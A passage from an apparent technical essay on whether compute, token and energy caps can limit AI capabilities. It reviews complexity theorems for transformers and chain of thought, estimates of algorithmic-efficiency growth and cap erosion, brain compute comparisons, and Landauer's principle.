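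A storage limit can still defeat a particular method. The 10 gigabytes that Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest would hold about 670 million of Hellman's entries for $N = 2^{60}$. By his formula, a search would then take about $3 \times 10^{18}$ steps, more than trying every key would take. However, a single table of that size would let the agent find about one key in 50,000 very quickly. The limit also has to cover whatever the agent can look up elsewhere. Morizumi suggests keeping precomputed data on the public internet, where it would take up no space on the agent's machine.

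The third repair is to count circuit size, as the WS1S theorem does. This means capping the product s × T for a machine with s gates, including its memory, that runs for T ticks. Theorems about circuit size then apply to the agent regardless of its training and data, but very few are strong enough to help.

For most tasks, then, a cap on circuit size has to rely on estimates from known methods, and counting gates alone doesn't make those estimates safe. Bernstein and Lange calculate that their attack on P-256 still comes to only about $2^{86}$ when they count gates. They prefer to multiply a chip's area by its running time, which is close to s × T. This measure counts a stored table for as long as the search lasts, even when the chip isn't reading from it. In the example with $2^{60}$ keys, each table has $2^{20}$ entries and takes $2^{20}$ steps to search. That makes $2^{40}$ per table and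 $2^{60}$ for all the tables together, the same as trying every key. On this measure, the P-256 database gives no real advantage either.

Bernstein and Lange also recommend counting only attacks that somebody could write down, which excludes the 192-bit string that nobody can find. Trained agents meet this condition because somebody has built them. A computation of limited size must have found any advice their weights contain, even if most of that computation happened long before the training run and nobody measured it.

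## What is proved about language models with a limited number of reasoning tokens

Developers often limit how many tokens a language model may write before it answers. For such a model, premise 2 has to cover only programs with the same architecture, not every program. This makes more proofs possible, but most of them are about idealised versions of the models people use.

### A token limit is also a step limit

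Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, *attention* gives every position a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. After each trip through the stack, called a *forward pass*, the model picks the next token, adds it to the text and starts again.

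A pass takes the same number of operations whether the question is easy or hard. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) reports that a Llama model with about 3 billion weights used 109,243,372,873 operations on each 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or an algebra puzzle. That is about 6.4 billion operations per token, or two per weight. The number per token differs between models, and attention increases it as the text gets longer. But for a given model and length of text, a cap on tokens also limits the number of operations.

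Most of these operations run in parallel. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that information moves up one layer at a time, so a pass through 30 layers has only 30 stages in sequence, however long the input is. The model gets more stages only by writing a token and reading it back. If it writes 100 tokens, it can go through up to 3,000 stages. These written intermediate steps are called a *chain of thought*.

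### What one forward pass can't do

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates and a number of layers that stays the same as the input grows. The circuits use NOT gates, along with AND, OR and majority gates that can each read any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

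The theorem assumes *log precision*, meaning that for an input of n tokens, the values inside the network have at most c log n bits, for some constant c. The proof replaces the transformer with a circuit, one operation at a time. A function of c log n bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit of three layers and polynomial size can contain a full table of its answers. Attention also has to add up n numbers, which majority gates can do in a fixed number of layers. If that number is a, a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit with

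$$3 + (9 + 2a)\,d$$

layers, whatever n is.

Keeping track of five cups while somebody rearranges them n times is a simple task that probably lies outside TC⁰. Combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes about log n rounds, which is quicker than following the rearrangements one by one. The task is among the hardest in NC¹, which is roughly the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with about log n layers. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no log-precision transformer can track the cups in one pass for every n.

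Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), it was even open as of August 2026 whether TC⁰ contains everything in P. Most theorists expect the classes to differ, but many of them had also expected the Exponential Time Hypothesis to hold.

It is proved without any conjecture that no log-precision transformer can answer every STRIPS planning question correctly in one pass. A program can evaluate the circuits in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof with memory that grows only as log n. By the *space hierarchy theorem*, the counterpart for memory of the time hierarchy theorem, that isn't enough memory for every problem in PSPACE, and STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete. This argument requires the same weights to be used for inputs of every length. If the circuits for different lengths may be unrelated, which amounts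 to a kind of advice, then proving that any specific problem is outside TC⁰ "remains a central open problem", according to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026).

These results concern exact answers on large enough inputs, without specifying a minimum size. In the cup example, if each layer carried out one round of pairing, 20 layers could handle about a million rearrangements. A token cap of zero therefore doesn't rule out the task at any length a model is likely to be given.

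### What a chain of thought adds

Let CoT(t) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing about t tokens, where t may depend on the input length n. Let TIME(t) be the set that some Turing machine can solve in about t steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors,

$$\text{TIME}(t) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t) \subseteq \text{TIME}(t^2 + n^2).$$

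The proof of the left-hand side uses a transformer in which each token records one step of the Turing machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol in the current cell, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position, then finds the last token written when the head was there and reads the symbol from it. The construction uses *saturated attention*, which averages equally over the positions with the highest score, and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers.

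How much a chain of thought helps depends on how fast its length grows with the input. A logarithmic number of tokens, about 20 for an input of a million, adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete reasoning problem that it would help with, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a log-precision transformer with that many tokens still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. With a linear number, a transformer can track the cups by writing down their order after each rearrangement, and it can simulate any other finite-state machine the same way. With a polynomial number, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

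These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may never produce them. Even so, the theorems make it hard to prove that a token cap rules out a task. If a Turing machine can do a task in t steps, some transformer can do it with about t tokens, so proving that every transformer needs more tokens would also prove that every Turing machine needs more steps.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a related theorem, that transformers with fixed-precision numbers can use T tokens to compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Proving that some problem in NP needs $n^2$ tokens in this setting would therefore also prove that it needs $n^2$ gates, which is far more than anyone has proved for a problem in NP.

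In the other direction, a lower bound on steps gives a lower bound on tokens. Perfect play in n × n chess takes exponentially many steps on some positions, so a transformer without tools needs exponentially many tokens for it. But *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this argument gives almost no useful token bounds for specific problems in P, because hardly any useful lower bounds on their running time are known.

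*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n tokens and any ε > 0, some problem is solvable with about $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ tokens but not with about r(n). The two inclusions above, together with the time hierarchy theorem, already showed that $r^9$ tokens can solve problems that r tokens can't. The new proof narrows this gap by padding inputs with meaningless symbols. A longer input has a larger budget, so if $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ tokens solved no more problems than r, padding would show that $r^{1+2\varepsilon}$ tokens didn't either. Repeating the argument would eventually show the same for $r^9$, which contradicts the earlier result. The proof uses the same idealised attention as Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, and doesn't identify a useful problem that needs the extra tokens.

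### Tasks that provably need many tokens

Theorists have proved larger bounds for simple tasks by assuming that attention is more limited. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies *unique hard attention*, in which each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in each layer, reads exactly one position. Without relying on any conjecture, the paper proves that deciding whether a string of n bits has an even number of ones takes a number of tokens proportional to n. It proves the same for finding the middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers and for finding the median of n numbers.

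The proof fixes a small share of the input bits in a way that limits the attention heads, so that each value in the network depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain of thought is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it, and therefore the answer, while many input bits are still free. But the correct answer depends on whether the number of ones is even, and changing any free bit changes that, so the model's answer must be wrong for some inputs.

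Tomlinson and colleagues instead limit the flow of information. In their model, wherever the text is cut, the part after the cut can depend on the part before it only through a summary of a bits and b individual tokens, where a and b stay fixed as the input grows. They prove that three tasks then need a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the input size: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding two numbers in a list whose sum with the last number is a multiple of m, and deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. For each task, they show that if the chain of reasoning is too short, there are two inputs with different answers that the model can't distinguish at any step, so it writes the same chain for both and gets one of them wrong.

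These bounds depend heavily on the model of attention. Checking for an even number of ones takes a long chain with unique hard attention, but only one token in Tomlinson and colleagues' model, because a single bit can summarise everything before the cut. Their first task, checking whether more than half the bits are ones, is easy for a head that averages over the whole input. Deployed models mostly use *softmax* attention, which gives every position some weight. Amiri and colleagues note that some transformers with softmax attention can check for an even number of ones without any chain of thought, although training rarely produces such transformers for long inputs.

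Changing the architecture can also shorten the chain. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) studies models that combine attention with another type of layer. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest looped transformers, which can run the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. Those repetitions wouldn't count toward a cap on written tokens.

### Models with and without their reasoning

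Tomlinson and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on their three tasks, with 500 questions at each input size and up to 101 items per question. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly always right, and its token use rose roughly in line with input size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on two of the tasks at the largest size, and was still right only about 75% of the time when comparing ones with zeros.

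The researchers then turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in its visible answer, using a set number of words. On the number-matching and route-finding tasks, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy at the largest size, while 200 words gave nearly perfect accuracy. When comparing ones with zeros, GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped to a wrong total.

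The growth in tokens agrees with the theorem, but the failures are evidence about GPT-5.2 as trained. An attention head that averages its inputs can compare the number of ones with the number of zeros in one pass, so the model's failure without reasoning doesn't show that a transformer needs reasoning tokens for this task. GPT-5.2 also needed far fewer tokens for some other tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, and could do these almost perfectly with no reasoning.

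He and colleagues prove a limit on a model's accuracy when its chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on what it wrote, such as filler or a copy of the question. If the replacement takes only a fixed number of passes to write, the model's accuracy can't exceed that of the best TC⁰ circuit of a certain size and depth. This holds for log-precision transformers however they were trained. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, that best accuracy is about 1 in 60 on long inputs in a version of the cup task with 60 allowed rearrangements, the same as guessing.

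In experiments on this task, small transformers trained to write out each step solved sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Erasing the steps reduced their accuracy to chance. Models trained to answer directly did well only up to a sequence length that increased with their number of layers.

He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of openly available models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing all the reasoning. When they kept only the beginning of the reasoning, accuracy depended largely on whether that part already stated the answer.

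Nobody knows the best accuracy a TC⁰ circuit could reach on these problems, so the drop doesn't show that the problems require written steps. These models had learned to work problems out in writing, and a model with different weights might solve more of them in one pass. The chess network, for example, learned to play at grandmaster level without search, using a fixed number of passes.

### Sikka and Sikka's argument about agents

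Sikka and Sikka draw a much broader conclusion from the fixed amount of computation in a pass. If a prompt has N tokens and the model represents each one by d numbers, a pass takes about $N^2 d$ operations. They state as a theorem that if the prompt contains a task of size n < N that takes $n^3$ steps or more, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate", and so will any agent based on it. They add that one agent can't reliably check another's work on such tasks.

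The paper's theorem doesn't follow. For a single pass, $n^3$ is less than $N^2 d$ whenever n is at most d, and d is in the thousands for many models. For larger tasks, the proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems need more steps, but not that the paper's examples are among them. The paper also treats schoolbook matrix multiplication as the minimum, although faster methods exist. Checking a product takes even fewer operations, only about $n^2$ with Freivalds's random test.

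An agent can also write more than one token, and each token brings another pass. For any problem in P, including those that take $n^3$ steps, there is a transformer that can solve it with polynomially many tokens. Sikka and Sikka reply that each pass in a reasoning model is still limited, and that real token budgets are too small for many complex tasks. The limit on each pass doesn't matter if the task can be split into small steps, as every Turing machine computation can.

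A token limit makes some tasks impossible because the answer is too long to write out. One example is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, so a model limited to 100,000 tokens can't list them all if each move takes at least one token. This doesn't show that the model can't work out how to solve the puzzle.

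Another of their examples is checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest. They don't allow the checker to use bounds, heuristics or approximations, and comparing the route with every other one would mean examining about $6 \times 10^{16}$ routes. But an exact method from the 1960s, which stores the best route through each subset of the cities, takes only about $20^2 \times 2^{20}$, or 420 million, steps. That is less than a tenth of the operations their Llama model performs per token.

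Larger versions of such problems are often manageable too. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow describes NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches, since existing tools solve or approximate many practical instances well. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) similarly urges care in drawing practical conclusions from impossibility proofs that use diagonal arguments.

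Tools weaken the argument further. An agent can write a short program for the Towers of Hanoi or call an existing route solver, so the computation happens outside the transformer. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems and groups of models can do more than a single model. Similarly, a token cap limits an agent's total computation only if the computation done by its tools is capped too, because a 200-token program can run for $10^{20}$ steps.

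## How fast the same computation buys more capability

A cap limits the number of operations, but developers get more capability from the same number every year. Estimates of how fast this happens come from records of past models and from experiments that rerun old methods, because theorems about faster algorithms don't predict how soon people will find those algorithms.

*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose developers needed $10^{24}$ operations in 2020 to train a model that reaches some test score, and only $10^{23}$ in 2023. Their methods have become ten times as efficient. *Effective compute* multiplies the actual operations by this factor:

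$$C_{\text{eff}} = E \times C.$$

Effective compute is $C \times E$, where $C$ is the number of operations and $E$ is the efficiency of the methods relative to those of a base year. With 2020 as the base year, a run of $10^{23}$ operations using the 2023 methods, which are 10 times as efficient, has an effective compute of $10^{24}$.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute for the largest models grows about 10× a year. Larger training runs account for roughly 4× of that, and a training cap would stop this part. The rest comes from better methods, which a cap doesn't limit directly.

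### The eight-month estimate

The best-known figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from language models on two standard sets of text, covering 2012 to 2023. The tests measure how well a model predicts the next word. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula in which prediction error falls as models get larger, as they train on more data, and as methods improve at a steady rate over time. They found that the computation needed for a given error had halved about every 8 months, which is a yearly gain of

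$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8.$$

Later writers usually round this to 3×.

The 90% interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months. Halving every 2 months would mean a gain of 64× a year, or about a billion-fold over five years. Halving every 22 months would mean a gain of about 1.5× a year, or about sevenfold over five years.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho describes a weakness of the method. The formula assumes that all developers' methods are equally good at any given time. In reality some developers are ahead, and if they also tend to use more or less computation than others, the formula attributes part of the improvement to the wrong cause. Ho cites a calculation in which growth could be up to nine times slower than his earlier paper estimated.

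The figure is also out of date, since its data end in 2023. The data cover only *pre-training*, the main phase, in which a model learns to predict text, and not *post-training*, the later phase in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

### Why later estimates range from 1.6× to 60× a year

The lowest estimates come from settings that leave little room for improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants train a language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. The rules fix the training data and limit the model to about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses the contest to estimate that efficiency at this scale rose by about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026. Entrants can also save time without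 saving operations, for example by keeping the chips busier. Those savings wouldn't help a developer whose cap counts operations, but they contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the life of the contest.

Better data adds to the gain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) paired training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years, then compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Each model was trained with at most $10^{19}$ operations. The newest text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, well below the 44 that multiplying the two factors would suggest.

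In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the physicist Steven Byrnes arrives at a similar rate from a single case, nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs about $73, roughly 600× less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this saving breaks down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from tuning software to the hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, by a combined 40× over seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

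He also thinks the core learning algorithms have improved by less than 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer and one correction to how developers balance model size against data. He suspects some higher estimates count the same progress twice, once as better software and once as better hardware.

Estimates based on the benchmark scores of released models are higher, partly because they capture some post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability and modelled a system's position on it as

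$$\text{capability} = k \log C + b,$$

where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by an amount Δ, the old methods need $e^{\Delta/k}$ times as much computation to keep up. Their main result was a gain of 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×. The range is wide because k is in the exponent and they could estimate it from only 12 models. For two models trained with the same computation, halving k would turn an estimated gain of 6× into 36×.

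The highest figures measure *catch-up*, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that some model already has. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model to do so. The rates for individual scores ran from about 2× to 30,000× a year, with a weighted average of about 60× and a median of 16×. Scher forecast a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

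One of Scher's examples compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better, with roughly a tenth of the training computation. At that pace, the training computation needed to reach a given level of performance would fall 40-fold a year.

A critic objected that two unusually inefficient models had set the starting points for Scher's lines. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the objection. The critic's own forecast for the next year worked out to about 13×, so the two disagreed less than the headline suggests.

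Catch-up is fast partly because the training computation counted for a distilled model excludes what was used to train the larger model it learned from. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Newer models also tend to reason at length before they answer, which shifts computation from training to use, where only a runtime cap would cover it.

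The closest evidence on runtime caps is about prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After accounting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. Byrnes thinks most of this comes from small models learning from ever-better large ones. Over the same period, the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. A runtime cap could therefore restrict the newest abilities while older ones come to need little enough compute to fit under it.

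Anson Ho's best guess for training as a whole, including post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He adds that the number might change from day to day. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of this quantity still differ by a factor of ten.

### How fast a cap would have to shrink

Suppose a training cap stays at C operations while efficiency rises by a factor of g each year. After t years, the effective compute available under the cap is $g^t \times C$. With a gain of 3× a year, five years give

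$$3^5 = 243.$$

Under Aguirre's proposed cap of $10^{27}$ operations, a developer could then train a model that would have needed $2.4 \times 10^{29}$ at the start. To hold capability constant, the regulator would have to lower the cap after t years to

$$\frac{C}{g^t}.$$

For a cap that starts at $10^{27}$, the estimates above imply very different schedules:

| Gain per year | Basis of the estimate | Cut needed each month | Cap after five years |
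|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach: small models, fixed data | 4% | $9.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues: text prediction, 2012–2023 | 9% | $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 10× | Epoch AI: best guess, with post-training | 17% | $1.0 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 20× | Scher: forecast for catch-up | 22% | $3.1 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 60× | Scher: headline rate for catch-up | 29% | $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ |

The last row is hard to believe as a five-year forecast. An H100 chip performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so it would perform $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations in about 21 minutes. Scher measured the rate over roughly two years, and it very probably can't continue for five.

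The relevant rate also depends on what people have already trained. The catch-up rates apply if somebody has built a model with more computation than the cap now allows, because developers under the cap can learn from its outputs. Otherwise, they have no stronger model to copy. Epoch AI similarly notes that distillation reduces the computation needed for existing capabilities but doesn't give access to higher ones. So a regulator who sets a cap above every past training run can expect slower erosion than one who tries to put an existing ability out of reach.

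Lowering the cap also makes it harder to enforce. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, smaller groups of chips become sufficient. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, limits on computation would probably stop working altogether.

The calculation assumes a steady rate, but AI systems that do AI research could change that rate. Tadepalli models whether their work could make progress keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers, and finds that it does in 49% of simulations. The share is 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. But the model covers only the chips that run the automated researchers. It leaves out the computation they would need for experiments and for training new models, which is what a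 training cap would restrict.

### Whether a cap also slows the gains

The strongest argument that a fixed cap would hold up better than these schedules imply is that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of language network before the transformer. Their models had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights. They measured how far each model's prediction error exceeded the lowest error possible on the text. With C operations of training, the excess was about

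$$39.7\,C^{-0.067} \text{ for LSTMs and } 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \text{ for transformers.}$$

The transformer's error falls faster as computation increases. If a transformer needs C′ operations to match an LSTM trained with C, setting the two formulas equal makes C′ proportional to $C^{0.72}$. The transformer's advantage, C/C′, therefore grows as

$$C^{0.28},$$

so ten times as much computation nearly doubles it. In the experiments, the advantage rose from about 8× to 29×. Extrapolating to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives 352×.

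At that scale, correcting the balance between model size and data multiplies the gain by another 3.7, and all the other improvements considered multiply it by only 2.6. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. At $10^{16}$ operations, the total may have been only 20×, or 1.3× a year. Better hardware alone would have brought a larger saving over that time.

The yearly rate can therefore reflect larger training runs rather than new methods. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, their methods would still have seemed to improve every year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues show that the same series of modern models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs and by 0% compared with ordinary transformers. A fixed cap would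 stop that apparent progress.

A cap might also keep researchers from discovering new methods. A method that is excellent at $10^{25}$ operations may look ordinary at $10^{20}$, so nobody would spend scarce computation on it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limits on computation could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) applies this result to caps. Using larger totals from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but only about every 13 months at a fixed $10^{18}$ operations. At the slower rate, efficiency would rise about 25× over five years, instead of 243×. Forethought spreads the fixed-scale gain of 155× over 2017 to 2025, but Gundlach's own post dates it to 2012 to 2023, which works out to 1.58× a year and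 about 10× over five years. Nearly all of the 155× comes from the switch to transformers, so the gain would be even smaller in a period without a comparable discovery.

This argument extrapolates a long way, though, from LSTM experiments that used fewer than $10^{17}$ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total of 3,360× could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even if the curves still matched the measured results at $10^{16}$ operations.

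Some gains shrink as models grow. Patel and Han expect careful selection of training text to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. The speedrun contest shows slightly larger gains for smaller models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to larger training runs, but finds that better methods matter much more for small, efficient models. For post-training, Forethought suspects that the benefits depend strongly on scale but knows of no conclusive evidence.

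Researchers can also discover a method with far less computation than the amount at which it helps most. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements used in two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap as low as the computation used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

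Even the transformer, the main example of a gain that depends on scale, took only about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations in the original paper's experiments. A cap of $10^{27}$ operations would have allowed those experiments 25 million times over. Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so the true totals were higher, but researchers with less computation would probably have used it more carefully. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, although experiments are getting bigger and caps around $10^{24}$ operations might have some effect by 2028.

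The level of the cap therefore matters. A cap of $10^{18}$ would have kept developers from most of the transformer's benefits. A cap of $10^{27}$ allows all the benefits found so far and leaves room for methods that work well only between $10^{22}$ and $10^{27}$, a range few people have had the computation to explore. Forethought acknowledges that past gains are a poor guide to what researchers might find in that range. For a fixed cap, fixed-scale rates near 1.6× a year seem a better starting point than 3×, at least for pre-training, but even at 1.6× the cap becomes ten times weaker in five years.

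### The human brain

The brain gives some idea of what limited computation can achieve that doesn't depend on any trend in AI. A common estimate is that a computer would need about $10^{15}$ operations per second to do what a brain does. Thirty years last about $9.5 \times 10^8$ seconds, so by the age of thirty a person's brain has performed the equivalent of

$$10^{15} \times 9.5 \times 10^8 \approx 10^{24}$$

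operations. By then, some people are expert mathematicians or engineers, and the figure covers both their learning and all the thinking they have done. It is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. The largest training runs have probably exceeded $10^{26}$ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which is a hundred times as many.

The rate of $10^{15}$ could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. One way to estimate such a rate is to multiply the number of connections between brain cells, roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$, by an assumed rate of about one signal per second and a few operations per signal. Nobody knows how many operations a signal is equivalent to. The true figure could be much higher if the chemistry inside each cell is important to the computation, or lower if many cells do the same job. At Bostrom's upper estimate of $10^{17}$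 operations per second, thirty years come to about $10^{26}$ operations, still a tenth of Aguirre's cap.

The estimate also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before the person was born. In the terms used for precomputation, the genome is advice that a child starts life with. It is fairly short, at about 3 billion letters of two bits each, and would fit in a gigabyte. But finding it took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error across enormous numbers of animals, and nobody knows how to turn it into a program. The estimate also excludes the work that produced what people learn from teachers and books.

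If the estimate is right and a computer can reproduce what the brain does, then some program, given about a gigabyte of the right starting information, reaches a human expert's level of reasoning within about $10^{24}$ steps. Premise 2 is then false for any task such an expert can do, at every higher cap that allows this starting information. So no theorem could show that $10^{27}$ operations are too few for these tasks, and a cap at that level would work only as long as nobody found such a program.

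Efficiency trends can't be used to predict when someone will find a much more efficient approach. They track improvements to a particular family of methods, and a different approach could achieve most of the possible reduction in computation at once. Byrnes expects a future type of AI to need very little computation to reach general human-level ability, though he has no working example. If he is right, a single discovery could leave the cap too high, even if a regulator had been lowering it by 9% a month to match the old trend.

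A cap below $10^{24}$ operations wouldn't guarantee safety, because the brain's methods may not be the most efficient, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy pointed out.

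## Whether an energy limit bounds computation

If energy use limited the number of steps a computer could take, a regulator could enforce a compute cap by rationing electricity. The regulator would not have to trust the agent's software, because an electricity meter sits outside the computer and works the same way whatever program is running. If every step took at least e joules, an agent with E joules could take at most E/e steps. A limit on power, which is energy per second, would limit the number of steps per second.

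This is a guarantee only if the minimum e holds for every possible machine, just as premise 2 has to hold for every program. Physics gives a minimum energy for erasing information and a maximum speed at which a system with a given energy can change, but neither is a minimum energy per step.

### The heat from erasing a bit

To erase a bit, a machine sets it to 0 whatever it held before. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that this must add entropy to the machine's surroundings, usually as heat. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of states a system might be in and k is Boltzmann's constant. In outline, the argument is:

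1. The laws of physics for the machine and its surroundings together are one-to-one, so two different situations never turn into exactly the same one.
2. Before the erasure, the memory may hold 0 or 1. Afterwards it holds 0 in both cases.
3. The two cases must still differ somewhere, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules.
4. The erasure halved W for the memory and lowered its entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much.

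At temperature T, this takes heat of at least

$$kT \ln 2,$$

or about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at a room temperature of 300 kelvin. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so it is enough for at most about $1.25 \times 10^{27}$ erasures.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is lower in colder surroundings. In deep space, at about 3 kelvin, the same energy would allow a hundred times as many erasures as at room temperature. Refrigerating a computer on Earth doesn't help, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cold saves. An energy meter could also undercount erasures. Bennett (2011) points out in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that a machine can get rid of entropy in forms other than heat, for example by disordering the arrangement of things around it.

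Physicists have confirmed the minimum in experiments. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a one-bit memory made from a microscopic bead in a trap with two hollows, left and right, which stand for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the hollows, pushed the bead to one side and raised the barrier again. The heat is too small to measure directly, but it can be calculated from the bead's path and the forces on it. As the erasures got slower, the average heat levelled off at kT ln 2. Hong (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, tested the principle on tiny magnets, which are closer to a practical memory.

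*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an apparent exception, an experiment with hollows of unequal size in which erasing a bit took less than kT ln 2 of work on average. Resetting the bead to the larger hollow takes little work, but moving it back to the smaller one to store new data takes extra work. Over a full cycle of writing and erasing, the minimum is still kT ln 2.

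### Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle doesn't by itself limit the number of steps in a computation, because not every step has to erase information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it loses no information and there is no minimum energy it must dissipate. An ordinary AND gate does lose information, because it gives 0 for three of the four possible pairs of inputs. John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy, but Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that this proved false.

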